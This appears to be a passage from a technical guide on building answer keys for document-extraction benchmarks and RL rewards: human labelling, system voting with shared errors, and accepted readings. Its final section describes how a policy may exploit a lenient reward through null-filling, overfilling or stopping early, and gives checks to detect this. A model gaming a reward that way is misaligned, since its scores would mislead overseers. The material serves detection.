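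Changing the training algorithm may not make up for errors in the answer key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), five newer algorithms did no better than plain GRPO when trained on mathematics problems with wrong answers. On a hard competition test, performance showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while a model trained on correct answers kept improving. The mathematics study in the previous section was more reassuring, because a model still improved after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Even so, correcting the key seems safer than relying on training to average out its errors.

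### Three ways to make a key

| Method | Example | Effort | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fill in every value | Contextual AI's ExtractBench | 67.9 hours for 35 documents | A slip, or one person's reading of an unclear field |
| Systems vote, and disputed values get a review | Real business documents in LlamaIndex's ExtractBench | Several model runs, plus review of disputes | A mistake that all the systems share |
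| A program prints known data | Long lists in LlamaIndex's ExtractBench | A program for each layout | A value that the page cuts off or shows in the wrong place |

Human labelling is slow, though the published times vary a lot. Ferguson and colleagues report 56.1 hours for seven company filings with 9,071 values, or about 22 seconds per value, but only 1.4 hours for six research papers with 1,998 values, or about 2.5 seconds per value. Nobody could type values that fast, so the annotators probably pasted in long lists of references.

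Paid human labels still contain errors. Wang and colleagues rejected any batch of receipts in which a field fell below 97% accuracy in their sample, and report a final average of 98.7%. At that accuracy, if errors were independent across the 19 fields, about 22% of receipts would still have at least one wrong value. Their checks also flagged receipts whose lines didn't add up to the total. This catches typing errors, but it may tempt an annotator to "correct" a receipt that is itself wrong.

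Using agreement among systems to build an answer key takes much less human work. Zhang and colleagues review only the values on which the systems disagree. Two coding agents independently inspect the document and decide whether a model made a mistake or the schema is ambiguous. If both are confident that a model made a mistake, the value can enter the draft key. A person reviews the cases that remain blocked. People may never see a value that the systems or the agents wrongly agree on.

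If three systems each get 5% of values wrong independently, all three will be wrong on only one value in 8,000. But if something misleads all three on 2% of the values, such as an amendment note on an earlier page, they may agree on a wrong answer for all of those. If the answer key is built from their votes, a better system that gets those values right then loses two percentage points. If one of the voting systems is also tested, it gets credit for the shared errors.

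Models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Extraction allows far more wrong answers, so models should agree by chance less often, but every model can still mistake a subtotal for the total next to it.

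Zhang and colleagues use systems from different families to reduce this problem, which helps, but perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that being from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 7 percentage points in one collection of tests and 2 in another. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, so replacing weak systems with strong ones may leave fewer errors in total but make a larger share of the remaining ones unanimous.

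Printing known data avoids this bias, since no model reads the values. The documents may be too regular, though, and a program can print a value where nobody can read it. LlamaIndex also makes degraded copies of 38 documents and keeps the original keys. If the damage completely hides a digit, the key still includes it, so a model that guesses the digit correctly gets credit and one that returns null doesn't. In VAREX, a language model assigns each printed value to a field, and it may swap a city and a state even though both values are exact.

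A useful check on a voting procedure would be to run it on printed documents whose correct values are known. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong would estimate how often shared mistakes enter the answer key, at least for similar documents.

### Several accepted readings

Some fields have more than one defensible answer even when the key is made carefully. Zhang and colleagues store a list of accepted readings for such a field, and an output passes if it matches any of them. If the Harbour invoice had no address or pound sign, the list for its date could contain both 3 April and 4 March. The lease that contradicts itself could have two accepted end dates.

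A clearer field description is better than a list when it can settle the question. For the lease, the description could specify the date in the registration certificate. Zhang and colleagues revise the schema this way when systems disagree because a description is ambiguous. A list is more suitable when the document itself is ambiguous.

The readings should be fixed before anyone sees the results, because adding one after a favoured system has failed gives that system an advantage. *EviSearch* (2026), a system for extracting clinical trial results, follows seven conventions that were fixed before any system was scored. For example, "not reached" counts as a value for a survival time, not as a blank. Its judge doesn't know which system produced an answer, and it judges identical answers only once.

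An answer key that lists acceptable values for each field separately can accept a wrong combination. Suppose an invoice prints its total as both £78.00 and €90.00. If the key accepts GBP or EUR for the currency and 78.00 or 90.00 for the total, then 90.00 with GBP passes. The key should store the acceptable pairs instead. A long list of readings also makes guessing easier, so a second score that accepts only the preferred reading is worth reporting.

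### Monitoring a training run

The most useful safeguard is a stricter score that doesn't affect the reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives a programming example in which a language model judge rewarded the policy but validation used software tests. For extraction, the stricter score could be exact match on a few hundred documents with carefully checked answer keys. If the reward rises while this score stays flat, the policy may be exploiting the reward's leniency. Repeatedly picking checkpoints by the strict score will fit the model to those documents too, so a separate set should be reserved for the final evaluation.

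Simple counts can show what has changed. Each count needs to be compared with the answer key separately for each field or document length, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average.

| Count | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nulls where the key has a value | Rising | Null-filling |
| Values where the key has a null | Rising | Overfilling |
| Length of a value divided by the key's length | Well above 1 | Copying surrounding text |
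| Records divided by the key's records | Falling on long lists | Stopping early |
| Records divided by the key's records | Above 1 | Duplicates or guesses |

The counts should cover the policy's raw output as well as the final result, because a later step can delete values the model found, as in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*. A sudden drop in the reward also deserves attention, as when Wang and colleagues' smallest model collapsed.

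People also need to read outputs with high rewards, because training reinforces them. It is best to start with those that have a high reward but a low strict score. People also need to read a random sample of the other high-reward outputs, because both scorers use the answer key and may share its mistakes.

A model's confidence rating for each value can help a person choose what to review. Goh and Mueller's CONSTRUCT makes five calls to a language model, which receives the document and the output but not the answer key, and combines the results into a score for each field. In their tests it found errors better than a single judge, though the tests used Cleanlab's own datasets. A value with a high reward and low confidence could be a false accept or an error in the key, and a person can decide which by reading the document.
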